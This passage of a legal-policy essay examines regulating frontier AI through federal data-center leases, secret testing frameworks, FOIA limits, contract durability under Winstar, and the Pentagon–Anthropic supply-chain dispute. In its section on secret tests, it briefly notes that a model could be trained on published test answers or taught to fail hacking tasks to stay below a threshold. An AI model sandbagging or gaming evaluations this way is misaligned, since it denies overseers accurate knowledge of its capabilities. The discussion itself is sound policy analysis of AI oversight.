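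People who live near a site can often comment during the environmental review, but that review covers matters such as water and air pollution, not what a model can do. Even a member of Congress may know little about a project by then, as happened at Fort Bliss. The Army chose Carlyle for the data center there in March 2026. The Texas Tribune reported that a Carlyle representative gave no details about the data center or its power supply at a community meeting that spring. In May, Representative Escobar (2026) wrote to the Army secretary asking about the project's footprint, its water and electricity demands, and whether local customers might bear some of the cost. The Army had already met with her office and held a public listening session, but officials still described many details as too preliminary to discuss. Escobar had heard figures approaching 2.5 gigawatts, while officials had told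 reporters the figure was three gigawatts.

The Army planned to begin the environmental review almost as soon as it signed a term sheet with Carlyle, and to finish before the end of the year. Escobar objected that this schedule would prevent the public from participating meaningfully. She also asked for a classified briefing on threats to the site, because the Army had not finished its security assessments. The letter contains no questions about model testing or the text of the lease. This is understandable because residents were still waiting to learn where the electricity would come from, but it means nobody outside the negotiations was pressing for AI safety terms in this exchange.

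A bill gives people more chances to object than hosting terms do, since legislators hold hearings and publish amendments. Legislators also make deals in private. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislative leaders on changes to it, including much lower penalties. But the public could read the agreed text when it went back to the legislature, and could vote against the people who passed it.

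### What the public can read

Solicitations such as the one for Oak Ridge are public, but the signed lease may contain very different terms. Anyone can request a lease under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires federal agencies to release records unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from a company. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in 2019, when it held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that an agency doesn't have to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Information qualifies if the company customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

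Lower courts have often ruled that terms an agency negotiated were not "obtained from" the company. On that reasoning, a requester should be able to get the testing clause, but probably not the tenant's security plan, financing or customer list. Without the customer list, a reader of the clause might not know whether it applies to any AI developer. The agency must also usually let the company object before releasing the company's information, which adds to the delay.

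An agency can avoid most of this by publishing the lease. The Energy Department's 2006 amendment to its uranium enrichment lease is public, and Pike County has published its draft terms for the PORTS-Pike campus. A data center lease could put guard schedules and network designs in a separate security plan and include the tenant's consent to publish everything else, which would place very little burden on the tenant.

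A statute is public from the start, but the evidence that developers comply with it may not be. California lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets and security if they explain the redactions. It also exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 2027, the state's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents without naming the companies. Californians will therefore have trouble judging whether a particular developer has complied.

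### How voluntary testing becomes a condition of business

The federal government already tests frontier models, though no statute requires it. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing testing agreements. The Commerce Department also announced then that it had renegotiated OpenAI's and Anthropic's original agreements to fit the administration's AI policy. It made CAISI, a civilian standards office, the industry's main contact for testing. At that point, CAISI was running the program and had publicly named the participating companies.

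The White House's June 2, 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second system. It told officials to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could help someone make a biological weapon and still fall below the threshold.

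Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the order "voluntary in form" but noted how much machinery it set up. Tillipman explains how this machinery could become compulsory for companies that want federal business.

Suppose an agency wants to buy an AI coding assistant. Its purchasing staff have no laboratory for testing whether the model can break into computer networks, and no access to the classified threat information that would help them judge the results. They would prefer a model that the government has already reviewed. The agency might begin by giving reviewed models a better score and later make the review a minimum requirement. A developer that declined the review could then no longer compete for the contract, even though it had broken no law.

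Something similar happened with accessible technology. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act required federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers began documenting their compliance, other customers asked for the same documents, and companies found it cheaper to sell one accessible product than two versions. But Congress wrote that requirement, so the cloud security program FedRAMP, which began as executive guidance, is a closer precedent for hosting terms.

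The new system showed early signs of being less open than CAISI's. Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that, about a week after Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. Testing continued. The order also lets officials decide when to share an assessment with the developer, and it creates no right that a company can enforce in court. The NSA can designate a model even if its developer never asked for a review.

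Officials also had stronger tools than persuasion. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes on June 12 to comply with an export-control directive. Anthropic suspended two of its models worldwide, and the department lifted the controls on June 30. Also in June, OpenAI agreed at the government's request to limit its new models to partners that officials had vetted. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, was suing for records at the time, so its account is an advocate's. But a developer that had watched these events would reasonably doubt how voluntary the next request was.

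### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework was not classified, but one official told Axios that the White House wasn't going to "broadcast" unclassified material "to everyone".

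The next day, officials showed the details to representatives of more than ten companies. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) adds that five Democratic senators had written to the White House asking for the criteria it used to assess models. They wanted clear, public rules set through legislation. So the companies at the meeting knew more about the review than the senators did.

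Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. According to the Axios reports that Protect Democracy cites, it covers closed models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security. Officials from several parts of the administration would review each model for 30 days, during which the developer would hold it in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log each use. Models whose weights anyone can download are exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*.

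Protect Democracy requested the text of the White House AI framework on August 7 and sued on September 1. That month, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The government released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and on October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list of withheld records.

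| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; secrecy under another statute; internal deliberation or legal advice |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation or legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security; secrecy under another statute; confidential business information |

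The national-security exemption covers only information that officials have properly classified, which is hard to reconcile with the August description of the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified some or all of it later, or the earlier description may have been imprecise. A judge could inspect the seven pages privately and decide, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in early November. The framework was still unpublished in early December.

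By then the administration had started another process. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes an "Accord on Super Intelligence" with six frontier developers. The new Super Intelligence Force is to put the accord into practice, and its head, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. The task force began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told AI labs to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That deadline should fall in February 2027. Self-regulation can be open to public scrutiny. A private body writes many of the rules for American stockbrokers, but a statute requires the Securities and Exchange Commission to publish most of that body's proposed rule changes for comment.

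The framework could also affect hosting terms. If a lease at Paducah required every frontier developer on the site to complete the federal pre-release review, the public could read that clause and still not know what the developers had to do.

### Strong against suppliers, weak against the government

Tillipman's main objection is that regulation by contract controls companies much better than it controls the government. A large supplier has good reason to accept whatever the government wants, because the government is its biggest customer, writes the rules and decides who may compete. The government's own promises are harder to enforce.

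The Pentagon and OpenAI negotiated their early 2026 agreement in a few days, and OpenAI announced it hours after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. After a backlash from users and AI company employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an amendment on social media. It says that OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used" to spy on people in the United States, consistent with applicable laws. Tillipman points out that the Pentagon is the first to interpret those laws. It could also argue that it had collected information about an American only incidentally, and so not intentionally. If OpenAI disagreed, any contractual remedy would probably come long after the surveillance. Without the full agreement, outsiders can't tell what other protections it contains.

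This criticism applies only partly to leases. If the aim is to make developers test their models, a contract that binds companies tightly serves that purpose. The worry about the government's own conduct applies more directly. Officials who test a model's hacking skills also learn how to use them, and the 2025 lease terms combined safety assessments with government access for military and intelligence purposes. A lease could forbid testers to pass a model to operational units, but if an agency broke that promise, the developer might never find out. A developer that did find out might prefer not to sue, because the government is its landlord.

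Public pressure did change OpenAI's agreement, so the agreement was not entirely secret and the government did not get everything it first accepted. Companies can also push back. Earlier drafts of the June order gave the government 90 days with a model, and officials cut this to 30 after technology leaders objected by phone. People without direct access to the president had no comparable chance to argue for a longer period.

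### Secret tests and a public standard

Defenders of the closed process have some good arguments. If the exact hacking tasks are published, developers can easily game the test by training a model on the answers, or by teaching it to fail those tasks and stay below the threshold. There can also be good reason to keep threat information secret, since a list of the attacks that most worry the NSA would reveal to an enemy where American networks are weak. Tillipman accepts that the test questions, scoring details and threat scenarios should stay confidential.

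Another reply is that legislatures also leave important details to private negotiation. Appointed experts worked with developers and other groups to write the EU's code of practice, and California lets each developer write its own safety framework. But the EU published the code's drafts and final text, and California requires large developers to publish their frameworks. In both cases, legislators had first set the basic duty in public. Delegating the details is easier to defend when outsiders can compare them with the law.

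Under Tillipman's proposal, CAISI would publish a common testing method and accredit outside assessors, who would test models securely under the same standards. The NSA would supply classified threat information in a confidential annex instead of controlling the whole designation.

The public part could explain which abilities officials test, who decides, how long a review lasts, what a designation triggers and how a developer can challenge it. The annex would hold the tasks and attack methods. Outsiders could then notice if officials took 60 days to complete a 30-day review or tested one company's models but not a rival's. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly calls for verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith".

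The threshold is the hardest item to assign to either the public standard or the secret annex. Officials could lower a secret threshold to catch a company they dislike without readers of the public standard noticing, but developers can aim just below a public one. One option is to publish a description of the threshold in words, such as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and keep the numerical score secret. An inspector with security clearance, from outside both the NSA and the agency that wants to use the model, could then check whether officials had applied the same score to everyone.

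Tillipman acknowledges that CAISI lacks the resources and statutory backing for this role. If developers chose and paid the accredited assessors, an assessor that wanted repeat business would have a reason to be lenient. Paying assessors from a government fund or assigning them at random would help, but either would probably need an act of Congress. Even so, the proposal is clearly better than withholding all seven pages, and agencies could adopt much of it under the June order, which doesn't require the framework to be secret. It would also suit leases well, because the lease could cite the public standard and only the tenant's cleared staff would need to see the annex.

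### Checking officials and helping outsiders

Someone also has to check whether officials enforce the duty. An agency that acts as landlord inspects its own tenant, and it may want the rent or the computing too much to report a breach. Congress's auditors and the agency's inspector general can examine its files, and the military must report its larger leases to congressional committees before signing them. A regulator enforcing a statute can be just as reluctant to act, but if it acts, it usually has to defend its case in court. A company fined by the European Commission can appeal to the EU's courts, and California's attorney general must prove a violation to a judge.

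If a tenant skips a test required by its lease and the untested model later breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital probably could not enforce the lease, because it did not sign it. In American law, outsiders can enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give them that right, and courts seldom find that intent in government contracts. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court held that public clinics could not sue drug companies for overcharging them in breach of pricing agreements with the federal government, even though the agreements existed to give such clinics lower prices. The hospital's claim would be weaker than the clinics', because the lease would not mention hospitals.

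AI statutes give the hospital limited help. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave civil penalties to the attorney general, although SB 53 lets some employees sue if their company punishes them for reporting a danger. The EU's AI Act lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about its provider, but the hospital could complain on that basis only if it had built something on the model. It would mostly have to rely on ordinary negligence law. In a negligence case, a breach of statute could be useful evidence because courts often treat a safety law as a guide to reasonable care. Breaking a promise made to someone else usually counts for less.

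A lease could give outsiders an express right to sue, but lenders would dislike a liability of unknown size. A less burdensome improvement would be to publish the tenant's yearly certificate that it had met the testing terms. The hospital's lawyers could then find out that a test was due and ask in court for the results.

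## Reversal by later administrations

President Biden ordered the hosting terms on January 14, 2025, in Executive Order 14141. President Trump revoked that order 190 days later, on July 23, through Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order revokes the old one in a single sentence and gives no reason.

Trump kept the idea of using federal land. His order directs the Pentagon to lease land on military bases competitively, and the Energy and Interior Departments to authorize projects on their sites. It adds loans, tax incentives and faster permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts. Military leases remain subject to "security and force protection considerations", which concern the safety of the base. The order has no terms on model weights, model evaluation or investors.

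The White House gave its reason in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It complained that Biden's order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements", but did not mention the security or evaluation terms. Those terms may have disappeared mainly because they were in the same document as a clean-power requirement that the new administration disliked. But Trump had also revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on the first day of the new term, so a separate order on model testing might not have lasted either. Still, a drafter who wants a safety duty to survive an election should probably keep it apart from more partisan policies.

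No company appears to have signed a lease under Biden's order. The departments were supposed to invite bids by March 31, 2025. In early April, while the order was still in force, the Energy Department published a *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), which stated that it was not a solicitation. The request cited Trump's January order on AI leadership as its policy basis. Its target was for data centers to start operating by the end of 2027, the date Biden's order had set for full capacity. It also suggested a lease term requiring developers to pay all construction and grid costs, much like the one in the White House's 2025 order. None of its suggested terms covered AI models.

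On July 24, the day after the revocation, the Department of Energy still expected solicitations "in the coming months" (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025). Breaking Defense described the Air Force's October 2025 offer as the Pentagon's first concrete step under Trump's order. The revocation therefore ended a plan before it had produced any contracts, so it isn't evidence of how well a signed safety clause would have survived.

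### Policy, clause and enforcement

A later administration can reverse a hosting duty by leaving it out of new leases, removing it from signed leases, or not enforcing it.

A policy of asking for AI safety duties in hosting terms is the easiest to change. A president can revoke an order in an afternoon, and a department can let the policy lapse even sooner, as the Energy Department's April request suggests. Any AI duty that officials now want at Savannah River, Fort Bliss or Dugway would still depend on that kind of policy, because the leases there are apparently still under negotiation.

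A clause in a signed lease is harder to remove because the lease binds both sides and doesn't depend on the order that led to the clause. If a company had signed the 2025 evaluation term in June, Trump's revocation of the order in July would not by itself have canceled its promise. But this protection covers only land already leased. Amentum is negotiating a phased lease at Savannah River, according to World Nuclear News, and a new administration could offer different terms for each later phase.

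Officials can stop enforcing a clause without signing or announcing anything, for example by never asking for the test results. A 25-year Army lease signed in 2027 would run through six presidential inaugurations, and each new administration would decide again how strictly to enforce the duty.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Winstar*

*United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) is the main U.S. Supreme Court case on what happens when the government signs a contract and then changes the law. It arose from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when hundreds of mortgage lenders known as thrifts failed. The federal fund that insured their deposits didn't have enough money to close them all, so regulators persuaded healthier firms and outside investors to take them over.

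A firm that bought a failing thrift took on debts much larger than the thrift's assets, so regulators let the buyer record the difference as an asset called "supervisory goodwill" and count it toward its legally required capital reserves. In 1989 Congress banned the practice. This left many buyers with too little capital, and regulators seized two of the three thrifts in the case. The thrifts sued for breach of contract and won by seven votes to two.

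One of the government's two main defenses was the unmistakability doctrine, under which courts read a contract as giving up a power to govern, such as the power to tax, only if it does so in unmistakable terms. The government argued that it had never clearly promised to keep the capital rules unchanged.

Justice David Souter, writing for four justices on this point, replied that the thrifts wanted the government to pay for changing the rules, because it had agreed to bear that risk, and weren't trying to stop Congress from changing them. He contrasted a promise of a tax exemption, which limits a power of government, with a contract to buy food for the army, which doesn't. Three other justices thought the doctrine did apply but that the government's promise was clear enough to satisfy it. A majority therefore agreed on the result but not on the reasoning, which makes the case harder to apply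 to new kinds of contracts.

The other defense was the sovereign-acts doctrine. In an older case, the Army delivered silk late to a buyer because the federal railroad authority had stopped silk shipments. The government owed the buyer nothing, since the stoppage was a "public and general" act and a private seller would not have been responsible for it. The defense failed in *Winstar*. Souter and two colleagues thought Congress had aimed the 1989 law largely at the government's own promises. They and a fourth justice also said the government couldn't treat a change in the law as an unforeseen event when the contracts had been written to deal with such a change.

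The ruling was expensive for the government. Thrifts and their investors filed about 120 related cases seeking roughly $30 billion in total, and the last one ended in 2015. Glendale Federal Bank, one of the three original plaintiffs, won $381 million, while several others won nothing because they couldn't prove their losses or for other reasons.

In 2000, the Court applied similar reasoning to federal leases. Two oil companies had paid $156 million for leases off the North Carolina coast. The leases specified which future rules the companies would have to follow. Congress then passed a separate law that delayed approval of their drilling plans, and the Court ordered the government to return the money.

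### A stricter duty, then a waived one

Suppose a developer signs a lease in 2027 that gives CAISI 30 days to test each model trained at the site before release. In 2029 a new administration wants 90 days. It can't rewrite the clause alone, so it persuades Congress to require 90 days of testing for every frontier developer in the country.

The developer has to obey the new law whatever its lease says, but whether the government owes it money depends on the lease. If the lease doesn't mention later laws, the developer will probably get nothing. Under the unmistakability doctrine, courts don't treat silence as a promise to leave the law unchanged. A testing rule for the whole industry also looks like a public and general act, for which the government generally doesn't owe contract damages.

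The result could be different if the government had promised to cover the cost of any longer testing period. At an illustrative $1 billion per month of delay, the extra 60 days would cost the developer about $2 billion per model, which taxpayers might have to pay. The plurality in *Winstar* conceded that such promises can discourage regulation by making it more expensive. A law that applied only to data centers on federal land would be even riskier for the government, because a court might see it as an attempt to get out of particular leases.

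A leasing official may not have the authority to make this promise. A statute let the thrift regulators guarantee buyers against loss, but the land-leasing statutes have no similar provision, and federal law generally forbids officials to make open-ended promises of money that Congress hasn't appropriated. A careful drafter would avoid the question by requiring the tenant to follow later AI laws of general application at its own expense. The oil leases show why that requirement should be worded broadly.

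An administration elected in 2028 that wanted less testing could delete the clause if the developer agreed. *Winstar* would not prevent this, because the doctrine protects the government's contract partner, and the developer would have consented. Federal officials generally can't give up a contract right without getting something in return, but a slightly higher rent might be enough. Officials could also avoid the paperwork by leaving the clause in place and not testing the models. Other companies and the public almost certainly couldn't sue to enforce the duty.

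A safety duty should protect the public first, but a signed lease gives more protection to the developer, because it does much more to stop a later government from tightening the duty than from relaxing it.

The clause still has some value if officials ignore it but leave it in the lease. Leases often provide that a landlord who overlooks a breach can still enforce the term later. With that provision, an administration taking office in 2033 could use the original 2027 clause to ask for the next model. If the lease had no such clause, the administration would have to negotiate a new duty with a tenant that had already built its data center and had little need to agree.

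### Equal employment by contract, 1965 to 2025

Executive Order 11246 is the best-known example of a contract duty that lasted for decades without a statute of its own. Signed by President Lyndon Johnson in September 1965, it barred most federal contractors from discriminating by race, color, religion or national origin, and a later amendment added sex. Contractors also had to take active steps to recruit and promote people from groups that employers had excluded. The Labor Department could investigate them and, in serious cases, bar them from federal work. By the time the order ended, it covered companies that employed about a fifth of American workers.

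The order survived several attempts to weaken it. In 1985 some of Ronald Reagan's officials drafted a replacement that would have made much of the program voluntary. The labor secretary and many large companies opposed the draft, and Reagan never signed it. By then large employers had built their personnel departments around the rules, and some preferred a familiar federal standard to the lawsuits that might follow its removal. Six Republican presidents, including Trump in his first term, left the order in place.

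Trump revoked Johnson's order on January 21, 2025, the second day of the new term. The revoking order let contractors follow the old rules for another 90 days and introduced the anti-DEI certification. On January 24, the acting labor secretary told staff to stop all investigations and enforcement under Johnson's order. A duty that had lasted more than 59 years effectively ended within the week, although many signed contracts still contained the clause.

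Two similar duties survived, set by laws from 1973 and 1974 that require federal contractors to take active steps to employ people with disabilities and certain veterans. The same office in the Labor Department enforced these laws against many of the same companies. The department paused enforcement in January 2025 and resumed it that July. It also proposed to drop some of the detailed disability rules, but only Congress could repeal the duties themselves.

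I find this the most useful comparison available because the companies, the regulator and the new president were all the same. The statutes kept the duties in place, though they didn't guarantee steady enforcement. Johnson's order lasted a long time, which also suggests that an executive policy can last if enough companies come to rely on it. AI hosting terms are far from having that many companies rely on them, since they would apply to a few sites, and most of the firms now negotiating for those sites don't train frontier models.

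### How durable AI statutes have been

Legislatures have changed their AI laws often enough that statutes can't be assumed to last. In November 2025, less than 16 months after the EU's AI Act entered into force, the European Commission proposed to postpone its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, and the proposal would have delayed some of them until as late as August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready.

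Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024, then delayed its start from February to June 2026. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act about three months after the governor signed it, cutting the maximum penalties by 90%.

Legislators made or proposed all of these changes before the duties took effect, when companies have the most to gain from a delay because they haven't yet paid to comply. The EU's duties for general-purpose models did start on schedule in August 2025, and the AI Office got its enforcement powers a year later as planned. California's SB 53 also took effect on time. These cases are too few and too recent to conclude that an AI duty is safe once it has started.

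Congress could end the state laws, and some members have tried. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Later that year, supporters failed to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill. The 2026 proposals had not become law by early December.

The Senate vote on state AI laws came 22 days before Trump revoked Executive Order 14141. Opponents of the state laws needed a majority in both chambers and couldn't get it, while Trump could revoke the order's hosting terms on his own. Statutes can also be overturned, but their opponents have to win a public vote first.

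A president can also decline to enforce a federal statute. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it and extended that order repeatedly while officials arranged a sale. But the law remained in force, and the companies that distributed the app sought written assurances that the government would not penalize them. A developer released from a lease clause needs no such assurance, because the duty no longer exists.

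State laws have some protection from reversal by a new federal administration because the president doesn't control the people who enforce them. California's attorney general can bring a case under SB 53 whoever is president.

### How contract conditions have been made to last

Of the federal frameworks that Tillipman describes hardening from policy into requirements, two are useful here because they survived changes of party.

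FedRAMP, the cloud security program, began in 2011 as guidance from the White House budget office. A cloud company that wanted federal customers had to pass a security review, which other agencies could reuse. Agencies came to depend on these reviews because few of them could do the work alone, and companies that had paid for approval had little reason to want the program abolished. Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in December 2022, 11 years after it began, but set the law to expire after five years.

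The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, CMMC, took longer, passing through four administrations and losing some of its original demands. It originated in a 2010 order by President Barack Obama on handling sensitive unclassified information. Trump's first administration announced the certification in 2019, after contractors had mostly vouched for their own security for years. Companies complained about the cost, especially for small suppliers, and Biden's administration cut the number of security levels from five to three. Trump's second administration began putting the final clause into contracts in November 2025.

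Both programs concern protection against hackers and spies, which both parties support. A duty to secure model weights therefore has a good chance of surviving a change of administration too. Model evaluation is more contested, but it has already survived one change of party in another form. The AI Safety Institute's 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were separate from Executive Order 14141, and the Trump administration renegotiated them instead of ending them. Officials may have wanted to know what the models could do even if they disagreed with their predecessors' reasons for testing them.

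These examples also suggest that a policy takes a long time to become hard to reverse. Eleven years is a long time in frontier AI, and a company could sign a 25-year lease before the policy reached that point.

Congress can avoid the wait by specifying the conditions at the start. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, it set terms that the Commerce Department had to include in its funding agreements with semiconductor companies. For ten years, for instance, recipients may not greatly expand advanced chip production in China or other countries of concern, and the government can recover the full award from any that do. Recipients also can't spend the money on share buybacks or dividends.

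The Commerce Department added terms of its own, including one that gave the government a share of unexpectedly high profits on large awards. In August 2025 the Trump administration changed its deal with the chipmaker Intel, taking about a tenth of the company's stock in return for funds that had mostly been promised as grants. The revised agreement dropped the profit-sharing term and many project milestones, which were the department's own terms. It kept the restrictions on foreign expansion, share buybacks and dividends, which the two sides had much less freedom to change because Congress had required them by statute.

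### What a statute on hosting terms would contain

Congress already sets one hosting term for military land by requiring tenants to pay at least fair market value. Biden's order required tenants to pay fair market value. Breaking Defense noted that bidders for Air Force land offered under Trump's order also had to offer at least that much, "as required by federal law". The two administrations disagreed about nearly every other burden on tenants, but neither could waive this one by executive order.

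A law on minimum AI safety terms could work the same way. The agencies would still choose the sites and negotiate most of each lease, but they could not sign a lease without the required terms. The table gives one possible version.

| Provision | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Apply to every new federal lease, renewal or later phase for a data center above 100 megawatts | A new administration drops the duty from its own leases |
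| Require protection of model weights under a named standard, with updates | Security terms become outdated |
| Admit a frontier developer only if it agrees to let CAISI test models trained at the site for 30 days before release | The lessee signs, but the developer doesn't |
| Require notice of stolen weights or escaped agents within 72 hours | The landlord learns about an incident from the news |
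| Allow a waiver only for one site and one year, with published reasons sent to Congress 30 days in advance | Officials quietly stop enforcing the duty |
| Make the tenant follow later general AI laws at its own cost | The government has to pay for a stricter law |

The waiver rule would matter most for durability. A secretary could still excuse a tenant but would have to explain the decision every year, and an official who ignored the rule would be breaking the law. Congress could strengthen the rule by having an inspector general report each year on whether CAISI had received the models.

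The law should also make its minimum terms part of every lease, even if officials leave them out. Procurement law has a similar rule. In a 1963 case, the government canceled a contract to build housing at an Army base, and the contractor claimed its lost profits because the contract had no clause allowing cancellation. The court read the standard clause into the contract because regulations required it and contractors were expected to know them. Courts have limited the rule to mandatory clauses that express important procurement policy, so it might not apply to a land lease outside the procurement rules unless Congress said so.

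Minimum terms would have drawbacks. If they were too strict, developers would build on private land, where the terms wouldn't apply, and the law would protect very little. Congress would also have to update the detailed provisions, such as the 30-day period. And a later Congress could repeal the whole law, since no Congress can stop its successors from changing ordinary legislation.

No bill that would set such terms for leases of federal land appears to have been introduced by early December 2026. The nearest measures cover government purchasing or regulate developers directly. The defense law Trump signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it buys, including model weights, and put them into its procurement rules. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a mandatory testing program for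 advanced AI at the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that deployed a system without taking part. Their bill would cover developers whether or not they used federal land. If Congress could pass it, the department would have much less need for a testing clause in its leases.

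## Unequal terms across firms

Until Congress sets minimum terms, two tenants on federal land can sign very different leases. The objection to this has four steps.

1. Officials negotiate hosting agreements one at a time.
2. Developers differ in bargaining strength and in political favor.
3. Developers whose models pose the same risk therefore end up with different duties.
4. These differences distort competition and make the public less safe.

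The best evidence comes from the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Officials bargained with Anthropic and OpenAI over the same uses of AI in the same week, and the two companies got very different results. The case applies only partly to leases, because Anthropic was a supplier rather than a tenant and the government wanted it to drop safety limits rather than accept new duties.

### The dispute over Claude

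The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to put its Claude models on GenAI.mil, an internal platform. Officials objected to a clause in the company's terms of use and asked for wording that allowed "all lawful uses", according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). Anthropic agreed to loosen its terms for national-security customers but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

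In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract within 180 days. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the language. Amodei refused on February 26. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that he also acknowledged that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help with the transition.

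The government did more than choose another supplier. On February 27 Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth also declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. The formal decision followed on March 3 and relied on section 3252 of title 10 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The department canceled its contracts but required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

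OpenAI's Pentagon agreement followed within hours. Tillipman explains that the two companies wanted similar limits but proposed to enforce them differently. Anthropic reportedly asked for explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and tied its limits to existing laws and Pentagon policies, which the Pentagon interprets. OpenAI also kept technical control of its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring around its model. The published terms don't settle what happens if those filters block a use that the Pentagon considers lawful.

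The Pentagon's reasons came largely from a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes using the court's opinion. Michael cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. These points reflected a broader claim that the military, not a private company, should decide which functions its AI tools can safely perform.

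Anthropic replied that Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. It suggested that the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding, and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". It believed the government was punishing it for disagreeing. Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that if Claude didn't meet the Pentagon's needs, the Pentagon could choose not to buy it (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

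### Two courts, two results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because only the D.C. Circuit can review a FASCSA decision. The cases had produced four main rulings by early December.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Northern District of California | Temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the ban on federal use |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the FASCSA designation but sped up the case |
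| August 27 | Northern District of California | Permanently blocked the section 3252 designation and most of the related measures |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the FASCSA designation, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it proper notice and a chance to respond. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier. But she noted that Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to provide its technology only days before he called the company a threat, and that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic's Mythos model. She concluded that Claude was "no riskier to the national security than any other 'black box' artificial intelligence model", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. That finding supports the claim that the government treated companies with similar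 risks differently.

The D.C. Circuit took a different view of the risk under FASCSA, which covers the danger that someone may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. A company that trains its model to refuse certain military tasks can therefore count as a supply-chain risk even if it does so openly and for good reasons. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

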